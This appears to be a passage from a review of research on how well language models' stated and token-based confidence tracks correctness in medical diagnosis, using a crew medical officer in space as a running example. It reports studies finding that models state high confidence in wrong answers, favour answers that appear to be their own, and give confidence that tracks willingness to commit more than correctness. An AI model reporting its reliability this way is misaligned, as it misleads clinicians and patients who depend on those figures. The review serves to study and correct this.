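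Across the nine models, the AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence and from 0.71 to 0.87 for token confidence. GPT-4o had the highest value on both. For each measure, Bentegeac and colleagues found the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. In 1,000 answers, GPT-4o would make about 110 errors. A clinician who double-checked every answer below the stated-confidence threshold would check about 380 answers and find 81 of the errors. With the token-confidence threshold, the clinician would check only about 280 answers and find 96 of the errors. Both thresholds would probably do a little worse on new questions, because the researchers chose and tested them on the same questions.

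The question format favored token confidence because the whole answer was one letter. For some small models, token confidence was less useful outside English. The token confidence of Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini had an AUROC of 0.56 on questions from the mainland Chinese licensing exam, compared with 0.71 on the US questions.

Extra medical training can make a model's calibration worse. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B with a version trained further on medical material. The medical version was more overconfident on both of the study's tests of medical jargon.

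### Scans and radiology reports

The crew medical officer in the appendicitis example would have ultrasound findings to enter. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, tested four models on 94 quiz cases from the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine. Each case had up to five images, a line or two of patient history and multiple-choice answers. Every model answered each case 20 times and stated its confidence each time.

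The researchers compared the first stated confidence with sampling agreement over the 20 repeats. They also devised a hybrid score, which multiplies an answer's share of the repeats by the average confidence stated for it. An answer that appeared in 12 of 20 repeats with an average confidence of 80% would score 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

| | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
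| Accuracy of first answer | 74% | 67% | 49% | 44% |
| AUROC, stated | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| AUROC, agreement | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| AUROC, hybrid | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| ECE, stated | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| ECE, agreement | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| ECE, hybrid | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.36 |

With only 94 cases, each AUROC is uncertain by about 0.1 in either direction, so only the large gap for Gemini 3 Pro is good evidence that agreement beats a single stated confidence figure. The hybrid's ECE is low partly because it multiplies two fractions, and the product is never higher than either of them. This lowers the confidence of any model, and all four of these were overconfident. The hybrid could make a well-calibrated model underconfident. Han and colleagues developed it on these same 94 cases and say it needs testing on others.

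Three of the models also answered the exam questions in Boie and colleagues' study. Between the exam questions and the ultrasound cases, ECE for stated confidence rose from 0.063 to 0.176 for GPT-5, from 0.127 to 0.468 for GPT-4o, and from 0.060 to 0.340 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was the best calibrated of the six on the exam questions. The prompts differed, and small samples inflate ECE, but neither is likely to explain an increase as large as Claude's. Its accuracy was 40 points lower on the ultrasound cases, and its stated confidence did not fall nearly as much.

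Measuring agreement between repeated answers also takes time. Twenty runs of GPT-5 took an average of 29 minutes in total per case, and the ten runs that the researchers considered sufficient took 16 minutes. Running them in parallel would be faster, if a crew's computer had the capacity.

Open-source models have similar problems with medical images. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that every model it tested was overconfident on all three sets of image questions, and that larger models were no better. In Boie and colleagues' study, by contrast, GPT-5 was better calibrated than its two smaller versions.

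A model that looks better calibrated on one measure can look worse on another. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark* compared a Claude model with a Gemini model on autoimmune diseases that cause blisters in the mouth. Gemini had the better expected calibration error (0.083 against 0.251), but Claude had the better Brier score (0.047 against 0.056).

*Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied a different task, explaining radiology reports to patients. The team generated 2,000 questions that patients might ask about 200 real reports. Three models answered each question twice, once with the patient's age, sex, race and insurance and once without, for a total of 12,000 answers. The models rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10. A fourth model graded the answers, and radiologists checked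 a tenth of the grades.

The researchers stress that 88% of the serious errors came with a confidence of 8 or more. Their counts for the three models add up to 129 of 146 errors, although the paper's abstract gives a total of 131. The models rated nearly all their answers 8 or higher, right or wrong, so the 88% is less striking than it seems. For GPT-4o mini, the study's error rates imply that about 99% of answers had such a rating, so the rating gave almost no warning of errors.

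Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings were somewhat useful. It rated only about 3% of its answers below 8, and rechecking just those would have caught 10 of its 26 serious errors but missed the other 16.

### Rare diseases with no list of options

*One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to a crew's situation. It used records of 2,000 real patients with confirmed diagnoses, nearly half of whom had "ultra-rare" diseases, which affect fewer than one person in 100,000. Each model received a list of findings, such as seizures or short stature, and had to name five possible diseases in its own words and state its confidence in each.

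Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open-weight model that a hospital could run on its own computers, put the right disease first in 40.6% of cases where the disease was at least as common as one in 100,000 ("less rare"), but in only 4.3% of ultra-rare cases. The expected calibration error (ECE) of its stated confidence rose from 0.42 to 0.73. If the model was overconfident at every level, its average stated confidence was roughly 80% in both groups, so a clinician would have seen about the same average confidence despite the large drop in accuracy.

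The model was nevertheless good at ranking its own answers to the ultra-rare cases, with an AUROC of 0.905. Two smaller models were close to chance (0.571 and 0.509). But good ranking can't make up for so few right answers. If a model is right in a fraction $p$ of all cases, and a clinician accepts only the most confident fraction $c$, the accuracy of the accepted answers is at most

$$\min\left(1, \frac{p}{c}\right)$$

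The model would get 43 of 1,000 ultra-rare cases right. Even if all 43 were among its 100 most confident answers, its accuracy on those 100 would be only 43%. In practice, when Jiang and colleagues accepted the most confident 16% of its answers, 16% of those were right.

Token confidence did even worse. Its AUROC for the same model was 0.79 on the less rare diseases and 0.36 on the ultra-rare ones. An AUROC below 0.5 means that wrong answers tended to have higher token confidence than right ones. A clinician who switched to token confidence after reading Bentegeac and colleagues' results on exam questions would have tended to trust the wrong diagnoses for ultra-rare diseases.

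Results for larger models are more encouraging. With reasoning switched on, DeepSeek-V4-Pro put the right disease first in 22.4% of the ultra-rare cases. Among the 10% of answers it was most confident in, about 79% were right. The 79% is a best-case figure, because many answers had the same stated confidence and the researchers broke ties in the model's favour. When ties were broken at random, only one of the three DeepSeek set-ups still reached the researchers' target of 50%.

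Rarity may not fully explain the gap between the two groups. More than a third of the less rare cases were of a single well-known disease, neurofibromatosis type 1. When the researchers gave every disease equal weight, the small models' accuracy on the less rare group dropped from about 40% to about 10%. Models may do well on diseases that doctors write about a lot, whether or not many people have them. The gap remained when the researchers compared diseases with similar numbers of published cases, but they could match only 13 pairs.

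Both groups are also rare by ordinary standards. No published study appears to test whether stated confidence is as well calibrated on rare conditions as on common ones within one test. Studies that compare common and rare conditions measure accuracy instead. For example, *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* found that four models did well on chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a common lung condition, but much less well on a rare disease. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026) reviewed six years of such work in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* and also focused on accuracy.

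GPT-5's ECE of 0.063 on exam questions and the ECE of 0.73 for ultra-rare diseases come from different models and different kinds of question. Either difference could account for much of the gap, so it may not be due to rarity.

*DDx-TRACE* (2026) tested more capable models without giving them answer options. It has 191 brain and spine imaging cases, 91% of which physicians classed as rare. A model starts with only the patient's history and has to ask for each scan. After every request, it lists four possible diagnoses with probabilities that add up to 100%. The benchmark's confidence score is the probability on correct or clinically acceptable diagnoses minus the probability on all the others. A score of $s$ means the model put $(1+s)/2$ of its probability on acceptable diagnoses.

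By the end of a case, Gemini 3 Flash had put 77% of its probability on acceptable diagnoses, compared with 59% for GPT-5.4 and 56% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The average for all 13 models was 47%. These figures reflect knowledge as well as calibration, since a well-calibrated model that spread its probability over four doubtful diagnoses could also score badly.

Unlike Jiang and colleagues, *DDx-TRACE* found that models did about as well on the rarer cases as on the others. But only 17 of the cases were not rare, and the physicians often disagreed about which cases were rare. The paper did not report calibration separately by rarity.

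A common disease can also look unusual in a particular patient. The closest evidence is from *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025), which tested models on images of people with atypical anatomy. Depending on the model, 41% to 95% of the errors were answers that would have been right for a typical body. Larger models did no better, and longer reasoning didn't help. The published results cover only accuracy, so we don't know how confident the models were in those answers. If they were as confident as on ordinary images, their stated confidence would not have warned users about these errors.

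### What exam questions leave out

An exam question normally contains every fact needed to answer it and lists the right answer among the options. A blind guess among thousands of diseases is almost always wrong, while a guess among four options has a fair chance of being right. The list also rules out cases where nobody has considered the true diagnosis. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) cites earlier research in which models that did well on standard medical questions often failed to notice when the right answer was missing from the options.

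Nazzal tested how a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, handles incomplete or contradictory facts. The model had to decide whether each of 45 invented patients with memory problems had Alzheimer-type disease or depression. It saw each case in three wordings and stated the probability that its choice was right. On the cases with a correct answer, it was underconfident, with 93.5% accuracy and a mean confidence of 78.4%. Its confidence generally fell when information was missing. In cases that Nazzal designed to be undecidable, the model always reported that it needed more information, but it still stated 64% to 71% confidence in its choice between the two diagnoses.

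Contradictory evidence caused more trouble because it lowered the model's accuracy much more than its confidence. When a patient had moderate signs of Alzheimer-type disease and some signs of depression, the model was right 44% of the time and stated 73% confidence. With clear evidence of the same strength, it was right every time and stated 85% confidence. This result comes from only three invented patients, each described in three wordings, so it supports running a larger test more than it supports a conclusion about models in general.

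Jiang and colleagues used real cases to test the effect of missing information. The patients' diagnoses were already known, so their records may have listed more of the relevant findings than doctors would have had at the start. The researchers therefore removed 30% of each patient's findings, beginning with the most informative, and asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro again with its reasoning switched off. Its accuracy on ultra-rare diseases fell from 18.6% to 5.6%. Among its most confident tenth of answers, accuracy fell from about 76% to 21.5%. The test was deliberately close to a worst case, but a crew with one ultrasound probe and no laboratory could easily lack the most informative findings.

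Real notes are also less tidy than exam questions. *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives* tested whether models could work out where in the brain epileptic seizures began from written descriptions of the seizures. Each model estimated the likelihood of each possible region, and the researchers calculated its confidence from those estimates, with more uneven estimates counting as higher confidence. Adding worked examples written by an epilepsy specialist raised this confidence by 21%, but high confidence still did not guarantee a correct answer.

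A patient's condition can also change during a case. A crew member's pain may move, a fever may start, or a first treatment may fail, and the medical officer would then need the model's confidence in its original diagnosis to fall accordingly. None of these studies tested whether it would. In *DDx-TRACE* the model gets more information as the case goes on, but the patient's condition stays the same.

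## Experiments on what changes the stated number

Two studies of medical exam questions got very different confidence figures from GPT-4o, but they used different questions as well as different prompts, so comparing them can't show what caused the difference. Other researchers have isolated the causes by keeping the question and answer fixed and changing one thing, such as the wording of the request, the scale or the supposed author of the answer. A few have altered the model's internal activity.

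### Token confidence depends on the text before the answer

Kim and Kang asked five open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, for a best guess and the probability that it was right. They used four question sets, giving 20 combinations of model and question set. For the rest of the experiment, they kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and remeasured only the token confidence.

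A program can calculate token confidence for any answer after any text, even if the model wrote the answer after different text. Kim and Kang calculated it once after the question alone and once after the full original prompt, which asked for a guess and a probability. The table gives averages over the 20 combinations.

| | Mean token confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence after a bare question | 15% | 0.309 | 0.568 |
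| Token confidence after the full prompt | 73% | 0.308 | 0.757 |
| Stated confidence | | 0.433 | 0.702 |

The two ECEs for token confidence are nearly equal only because large changes in opposite directions cancelled out. A mean of 15% is close to a model's accuracy on questions it usually gets wrong, and a mean of 73% is close on questions it usually gets right. Within a single combination, changing the prompt moved the gap between the ECEs of stated and token confidence by 0.287 on average. That gap averaged 0.304 after a bare question, so the prompt's effect was about as large as the difference researchers were trying to measure. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the prompt clearly changed whether stated or token confidence was better calibrated.

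In all 20 combinations, token confidence discriminated better between correct and incorrect answers when measured after the full prompt than after the bare question. Stated confidence scored 0.702, which is higher than token confidence after the bare question (0.568) but lower than token confidence after the full prompt (0.757). Two teams studying the same answers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which measure is better, depending on which prompt they used for token confidence.

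According to Kim and Kang, some earlier teams measured token confidence using the prompt that had produced the answer, some used a prompt that also asked for confidence, and some didn't report which they used. This could explain why Tian and colleagues favoured stated confidence while another team found token confidence better on less common questions. It probably isn't the only reason, because the studies also used different models and questions.

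Most of the change came from the instruction to give a short answer. When the prompt contained only the question, stated confidence had an AUROC 0.153 higher than token confidence. After an instruction to reply with only a short guess was added, token confidence was higher by 0.019, and adding the request for a probability increased that difference to 0.055. Kim and Kang found the same kind of shift in four larger open models, the biggest with 72 billion parameters, but they didn't test any closed models.

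When the models answered multiple-choice questions with a letter, the prompt had much less effect on ranking and never changed which measure had the higher AUROC. Bentegeac and colleagues' finding that token confidence ranked exam answers better is therefore probably sound. The models in Jiang and colleagues' study named rare diseases in their own words, so their token confidence may depend much more on the prompt.

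A confidence cut-off chosen with one prompt may not work with another. Suppose engineers test an onboard model and decide that the crew should double-check any diagnosis with a token confidence below 70%. If somebody later rewrites the prompt, the same diagnosis could cross the cut-off, and the engineers would have to repeat their tests.

### Rewording the request

Stated confidence also changes with the prompt. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) kept each model's answer the same and asked for its confidence in seven ways. They asked for a "probability", a "certainty" or a "confidence", changed the range from 0–1 to 0–10 or 0–100%, or offered set phrases from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". They tested nine models, including GPT-4o and open models with 7 to 123 billion parameters.

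When researchers reworded their request for confidence, GPT-4o stated anything from 5% to 95% for the same answer to a question about a children's television series, with an average of 70%. They chose this question as an illustration, so it doesn't show how large the variation usually is. On average, stated confidence still varied more with wording than confidence measured by any of the other four methods they tested. The comparison was not exact, because they reworded the request for confidence when testing stated confidence, but the request for an answer when testing the other methods. GPT-4o and the largest open model varied less than the small models.

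All the prompts were in English, so these results don't show how much the stated number would change if an international crew asked its questions in Russian, Japanese, or hurried second-language English.

Xia and colleagues also checked whether confidence changed when the answer did. On their measure of this, stated confidence scored below a baseline of random numbers. Ordinary tests can miss the fault completely, as a simulation in the same paper shows. Suppose a model's chance of being right, $q$, varies evenly between 0 and 1 from question to question, and the model always states $q$, whatever answer it has given. It is perfectly calibrated, and its expected Brier score is good:

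$$\int_0^1 q(1-q)\,dq = \tfrac{1}{6} \approx 0.17$$

Its AUROC is good too. Right answers come mostly from easy questions, so their confidences have density $2q$, and the share of wrong answers with a confidence below $q$ is $2q - q^2$. The chance that a right answer outranks a wrong one is therefore

$$\int_0^1 2q\,(2q - q^2)\,dq = \tfrac{5}{6} \approx 0.83$$

Yet this model would state the same confidence in appendicitis as in a kidney stone for the same patient. A medical officer who asked about both would learn how difficult the case was but not which condition to treat. The high AUROC comes entirely from comparing answers to different questions.

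### A handful of favourite numbers

The usual confidence scale from 0 to 100 is much coarser in practice than it looks. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four open models on general knowledge, arithmetic word problems and common misconceptions. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 whole numbers on the scale, and its three most common answers made up between 78% and 92% of its replies.

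Gemini stated exactly 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. It was right on 78% of all the questions, so a stated 100 was hardly a better sign of a correct answer than its other numbers. This is hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 0.79 that Dai and Wang also report for Gemini. GPT-5.2 stated 95 most often and was right on 85% of those questions. All these figures are averages over three question sets and may hide differences between them.

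When a model states the same number very often, a small change to a cut-off can change many decisions. The two Llama 4 models in the study stated 90 more often than any other number, in 36% and 39% of their replies. With either model, changing a rule from "act at 90% or more" to "act above 90%" would change the decision in more than a third of cases.

Dai and Wang then tried other scales and found that 0 to 20 worked better than 0 to 100 for every model, while 0 to 5 was too coarse. They scored each scale by *metacognitive efficiency*, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, relative to how well it could have given the model's performance on the task. A score of 1 means that no information was lost. Switching from 0–100 to 0–20 is an easy change, and it raised the score modestly, from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini.

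Restricting the range did not help. When the researchers allowed only numbers from 60 to 100, with 60 now meaning no confidence, the models still mostly gave numbers near the top. A crew using such a scale would be seeing the model's old habit of choosing high numbers, even though the numbers now had different meanings.

### Whose answer the model is rating

Chat software marks each piece of text as coming from the user or from the model. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, used these marks to test whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have written it. They placed the same answer to the same question in either the model's earlier reply or the user's message, and asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. The table shows how much more confidence six open models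 stated when the answer appeared to be their own. For the last column, the models chose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high", which the researchers converted to evenly spaced numbers.

| Model (parameters) | Extra confidence, as a percentage | Extra confidence, in words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 8 points | 24 points |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 2 points | 3 points |
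| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 20 points | 42 points |
| Qwen3 (30 billion) | 35 points | 46 points |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 12 points | 27 points |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 32 points | 20 points |

The effect almost vanished in the largest model, but it did not shrink steadily with size. For percentages, it was larger in the bigger Qwen and Gemma models than in the smaller ones.

The researchers recommend presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it. A medical officer could do this by pasting the diagnosis into a new conversation. This improved calibration in the researchers' tests, but they asked the model about all four options for each question, three of which were wrong. Any method that lowered confidence across all answers would have seemed to improve calibration on such a set. If a model gets most of its answers right, the same method might make it underconfident.

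Kim and Kang found that models had a weaker preference for their own answers when the answers were not attributed to anyone. The models stated 4.4 points more confidence in their own wrong answers than in another model's wrong answers to the same questions, and about as much confidence in their own wrong answers as in the correct answers. The preference may therefore partly come from how familiar an answer is to a model, regardless of who appears to have written it. Wording also affected stated confidence. On trivia questions with several accepted answers, confidence was 11 points higher when the researchers supplied the standard form of a correct answer than when they supplied the first alternative listed.

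In the same experiment, when Kim and Kang supplied the answers, correct ones received only 5.6 points more confidence than plausible wrong ones, and in 22% of pairs the correct answer received less. An officer who asks a small open model to rate a suspected diagnosis as a second opinion would get little protection against a plausible mistake.

### Suggestions and wrong premises

Simply mentioning a possible answer can raise a model's confidence in it. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) gives the example of a model that has little information about a person named Kang Ji-hwan. The model might state 60% confidence that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% confidence that he was born in 1990.

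To test for this, they had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, produce ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions and judge separately whether each was correct. They took the probability the model gave to "yes" as its confidence. If at most one candidate can be correct, these confidences should add up to no more than 1. The total often exceeded 1 and tended to be higher on questions the model had answered wrongly, so the suggestion had the most effect where the model's knowledge was worst.

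Their remedy is to ask about rival answers too and divide by the total. If $c_0$ is the confidence in the main answer and $c_1$ to $c_K$ are the confidences in $K$ rivals, then

$$\text{adjusted confidence} = \frac{c_0}{\max(1,\; c_0 + c_1 + \cdots + c_K)}$$

Suppose the onboard model states 90% for appendicitis, 60% for a kidney stone and 50% for a bowel obstruction, each in a separate conversation. These add up to 200%, so dividing by the total gives an adjusted confidence of 45% in appendicitis. The full method also gives less weight to overlapping alternatives and averages the result with sampling agreement. Compared with the best competing method, it lowered ECE by an average of 0.077 on trivia and 0.092 on a harder set of factual questions.

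The division assumes that only one answer can be true, which is reasonable for a birth year, but a patient can have two conditions at once. The method also doesn't ensure that the right diagnosis is on the list. Still, a crew can make the comparison in an ordinary chat window, and an officer who had asked only "How likely is appendicitis?" would have seen 90% and had no reason to doubt it.

In *CaliDist*, Jawad and Caragea (2026) tested models by adding misleading lines to prompts for short classification tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence contradicts another. Some lines were false claims of authority, such as a statement that Wikipedia gives a different answer. Others were leading questions, or remarks inserted into the material that the model had to judge.

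They measured how easily each answer changed. With $k$ misleading prompts, the instability is

$$\mu = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}\{\tilde{y}_j \neq \hat{y}\}\, p_j$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the original answer, $\tilde{y}_j$ is the answer to the $j$-th misleading prompt and $p_j$ is the model's confidence in that new answer. If two prompts out of four change the diagnosis, with confidences of 80% and 60%, then $\mu = (0.8 + 0.6)/4 = 0.35$. Original answers with an instability of 0.2 or less were often right more than 80% or 90% of the time, and accuracy fell sharply as instability rose. By lowering the confidence of unstable answers, Jawad and Caragea cut the average ECE across seven sets of tasks and six models from 0.23 to 0.07. They needed marked examples of each task to set the size of the correction, and for a rare emergency there may be none.

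A crew could borrow the idea by adding a deliberately doubtful remark in favour of each rival diagnosis and seeing whether the model switches. A switch after a sincere remark would be much harder to interpret. If an officer writes that mission control suspects a kidney stone and the model changes its diagnosis, it may have followed a wrong premise or taken in useful evidence. The researchers could tell which had happened because they knew the right answers.

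A model can keep the same answer every time it is challenged and still be wrong. In *From Sampling to Cognition*, Li, He and colleagues found trivia questions to which Llama-3-8B gave the same wrong answer ten times out of ten.

Jawad and Caragea also put the misleading line into the original prompt, whereas a crew member who disagrees with a diagnosis will usually object after the model has given it, perhaps several times. The conversation then includes the model's earlier answer. The model's preference for its own answers would raise its confidence in that diagnosis, while the user's suggestion would shift it towards the rival diagnosis. These experiments do not show which effect would be stronger.

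### Reading and altering a model's internal activity

A language model computes a list of several thousand numbers, called *activations*, for every token it processes, and updates the list layer by layer. Researchers who have the model's weights can record and change these numbers.

A *probe* is a simple formula that predicts something from the activations. To build one, researchers record the activations $h$ for many questions, mark the model's answers right or wrong, and fit a weighted sum $w \cdot h + b$ that separates the two groups. If the formula works on new questions, the activations contain information about whether the answer is right, though the model may not use it.

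*Steering* tests what the activations do. Researchers take the average activations from cases with high stated confidence and subtract the average from cases with low stated confidence. The result is a direction $v$. They then add a multiple of it to the activations while the model is running:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

If the stated number rises when $\alpha$ is positive and falls when it is negative, the direction affects what the model states. Both methods require open weights, so the results about model internals here come from models with 3 to 31 billion parameters. Larger commercial models may work differently.

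In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used steering to test whether a model works out its confidence only when asked, or assesses the answer while writing it and looks up the result later. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, one of the company's open models, and the evidence favoured the second explanation.

The key position was the line break immediately after the answer. A model processes text in order, so the activations there cannot depend on a later request for confidence, yet steering them changed the confidence Gemma stated. In another experiment, the researchers transplanted the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, even though the text of the question and answer stayed the same. Transplants between two high-confidence questions had no such systematic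 effect. When the researchers blocked the final position from attending directly to the question and answer, the results again indicated that the model was retrieving a stored assessment.

The stored assessment also explained differences in stated confidence that token probabilities could not, so the number reflected more than how fluently the model produced the answer. The researchers saw similar results in a 7-billion-parameter model and a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model, though in the main experiments they told the model not to reason step by step. Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, so the assessment was informative but far from reliable.

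In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the inflation in two models with only 3 billion parameters. They replaced a model's confident wrong answers with the right ones and, in cases where its confidence dropped, looked for the parts of the model whose activity changed. Removing fewer than 0.6% of the connections between components eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers.

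Altering ten of the components greatly improved calibration. On a set of trivia questions, one intervention reduced the ECE of Llama-3.2-3B from 0.570 to 0.018, with a Brier score of 0.161. But a model that was right on 20% of the questions and stated 20% every time would do about as well, with an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16, so the intervention may mostly have lowered the stated confidence on every question to about the model's average accuracy. A gentler intervention gave a worse ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146), which suggests that it kept more of the difference in stated confidence between right and wrong answers.

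### Commitment and correctness

A later paper, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), examined what the stored assessment measures. Eight models answered a question and then stated their confidence in the answer. In a second stage, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". The first stage did not mention this choice.

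Kumaran calculated two AUROCs for the same confidence figures, one for predicting whether the answer was right and the other for predicting whether the model would stand by it. For stated confidence, the second AUROC was higher by 0.16 on average across all the combinations of models, question sets and prompts. Token confidence predicted both about equally well. The gap for stated confidence was about as large in the four reasoning models as in the others. The eight models included GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, so this part of the evidence does not come only from small open models.

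Applying a cut-off to an honest confidence estimate can produce such a gap. In the ten hypothetical diagnoses used earlier to illustrate AUROC, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.75 for correctness. Suppose the model keeps every diagnosis it gave at 70% or more and withdraws the two at 50%. Its confidence then predicts its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, so the gap is 0.25.

To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token confidence could account for. If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should have predicted nothing. In the four models that did not reason first, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). Part of stated confidence therefore seems to reflect a readiness to commit that is unrelated to being correct.

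This argument depends on token confidence capturing most of a model's evidence about its answer. That is plausible for the models without reasoning, for which token confidence predicted correctness better than stated confidence did. It is less plausible for reasoning models, whose answer is often determined before they write its final letter. Stated confidence was the better predictor in four of the seven comparisons available for these models.

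Probes gave similar results in Gemma 4 31B. One probe used the activations just after the answer to predict whether the model would later stand by it, with an AUROC of 0.94. Another predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of only 0.66. Steering along the part of the confidence direction unrelated to token confidence also changed how often the model withdrew its answers.

Stated confidence gave some information about whether an answer was correct, and every model withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones. But a medical officer who sees "90% sure" may mainly be learning that the model will not withdraw its answer if challenged. If so, asking "Do you stand by that?" would add very little, because the reply depends on much the same internal state as the number.

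### Whether models hold better information than they state

Miao and Ungar (2026) are more hopeful. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, they argue that models contain good information about their own accuracy but fail to use it when they state a number. Their evidence comes from open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

They had each model answer every question 50 times and recorded how often it was right. A probe could predict this accuracy from the activations, even when the prompt did not mention confidence. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy after the researchers had grouped similar questions together. A second probe predicted the confidence that the model stated. Miao and Ungar then compared the two directions, $u$ and $v$, by the cosine of the angle between them:

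$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine between the two directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer, where 1 means that the directions are the same and 0 means that they are perpendicular. The researchers interpret this to mean that the model has one internal scale for how likely it is to be right and another for how confident it will claim to be, with almost no connection between them.

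A cosine near zero shows only that the two probes have no special alignment. Activations have thousands of dimensions, and two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude. The quantities the probes measure could still rise and fall together across questions if the activations tend to change in ways that affect both.

Whether a prompt asks for the answer and the confidence together also seems to matter. In a different calculation of the two directions, their cosine was as high as 0.26 when Qwen only rated its chance of answering correctly, without answering. The cosine fell as low as −0.63 when Qwen solved the problem and rated itself in the same reply, so the activity associated with higher confidence pointed away from that associated with higher accuracy. This is a reason to ask for the confidence in a separate step, though it may not apply to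 current reasoning models, which Michael and colleagues found to be better calibrated than chat models on several kinds of question.

The strongest support for the hopeful view comes from a system Miao and Ungar built, which reads the accuracy probe and then steers the stated number to match it. The system reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven. Steering could not have tied the number to accuracy if the activations had contained no information about it.

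Studies disagree about how much unused information the activations hold. In Gemma 4, Kumaran's correctness probe did about as well as a formula that combined the stated and token confidences, so the activations held little information that the model's outputs didn't already provide. However, Kumaran's probe predicted whether a single answer to an obscure factual question was correct, whereas Miao and Ungar's predicted an average over 50 attempts, which is much less subject to chance. A model's activations may also hold real information about its accuracy on mathematics or common knowledge, but almost none about its accuracy on obscure facts.

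A crew running an open model could in principle replace the stated number with a probe's estimate, but someone would first have to fit the probe to questions with known answers. Miao and Ungar showed that a steering direction taken from mathematics problems also raised and lowered stated confidence on trivia and general knowledge. The number can therefore be adjusted on new subjects, but the system still needs the accuracy probe to determine which way to adjust it, and an error in the probe's estimate for an unfamiliar illness would also make the displayed number wrong.

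## What happens to calibration on unfamiliar cases

Suppose a model labels each of its answers either "sure" or "not sure". It puts "sure" on 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, so the word is a real but imperfect sign that an answer is right. If the model's accuracy is $a$, the share of its "sure" answers that are right is

$$\frac{0.8a}{0.8a + 0.4(1-a)}$$

| Accuracy on this kind of case | "Sure" answers that are right | "Not sure" answers that are right |
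|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 75% |
| 50% | 67% | 25% |
| 10% | 18% | 4% |

The AUROC is 0.70 in every row because the model separates right answers from wrong ones equally well throughout, but calibration still fails. A crew that had learned from ordinary cases to read "sure" as a 95% chance of being right would find a third of the "sure" answers wrong on cases where the model's accuracy was 50%. Engineers who knew the accuracy on the new cases could fix this by telling the crew to read "sure" as 67%.

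The problem is worse if discrimination falls too. Suppose that on the unfamiliar cases the model puts "sure" on 70% of its wrong answers instead of 40%. At 50% accuracy, only 53% of the "sure" answers are right, and the AUROC drops to 0.55. Engineers could restore calibration by telling the crew to read "sure" as a 53% chance of being right, but the label would barely help the crew decide which answers to trust.

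Both problems come from *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases people used to train or check a system and the cases it now meets. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car trained in San Francisco that then meets snow in Boston. Engineers can prepare for snow if they expect the move, but not for a shift that nobody has foreseen. They also can't train a dependable "none of the above" response, because they have no data representing everything the system might meet. Unfamiliar cases are also often harder, and Michael and colleagues found that models were most overconfident on hard tasks.

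In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran what they believed was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of uncertainty methods for classification models under distribution shift. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites that comparison as evidence that corrections applied after training perform poorly under shift.

### Training a model to state calibrated confidence

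Developers can reward a model for accurate confidence while they train it to solve problems. One method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), builds on the Brier score. For an answer with mark $y$ (1 or 0) and stated confidence $c$, the reward is

$$y - (c-y)^2$$

A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence but −0.04 at 20%, so a model scores better by stating low confidence when its answer is probably wrong.

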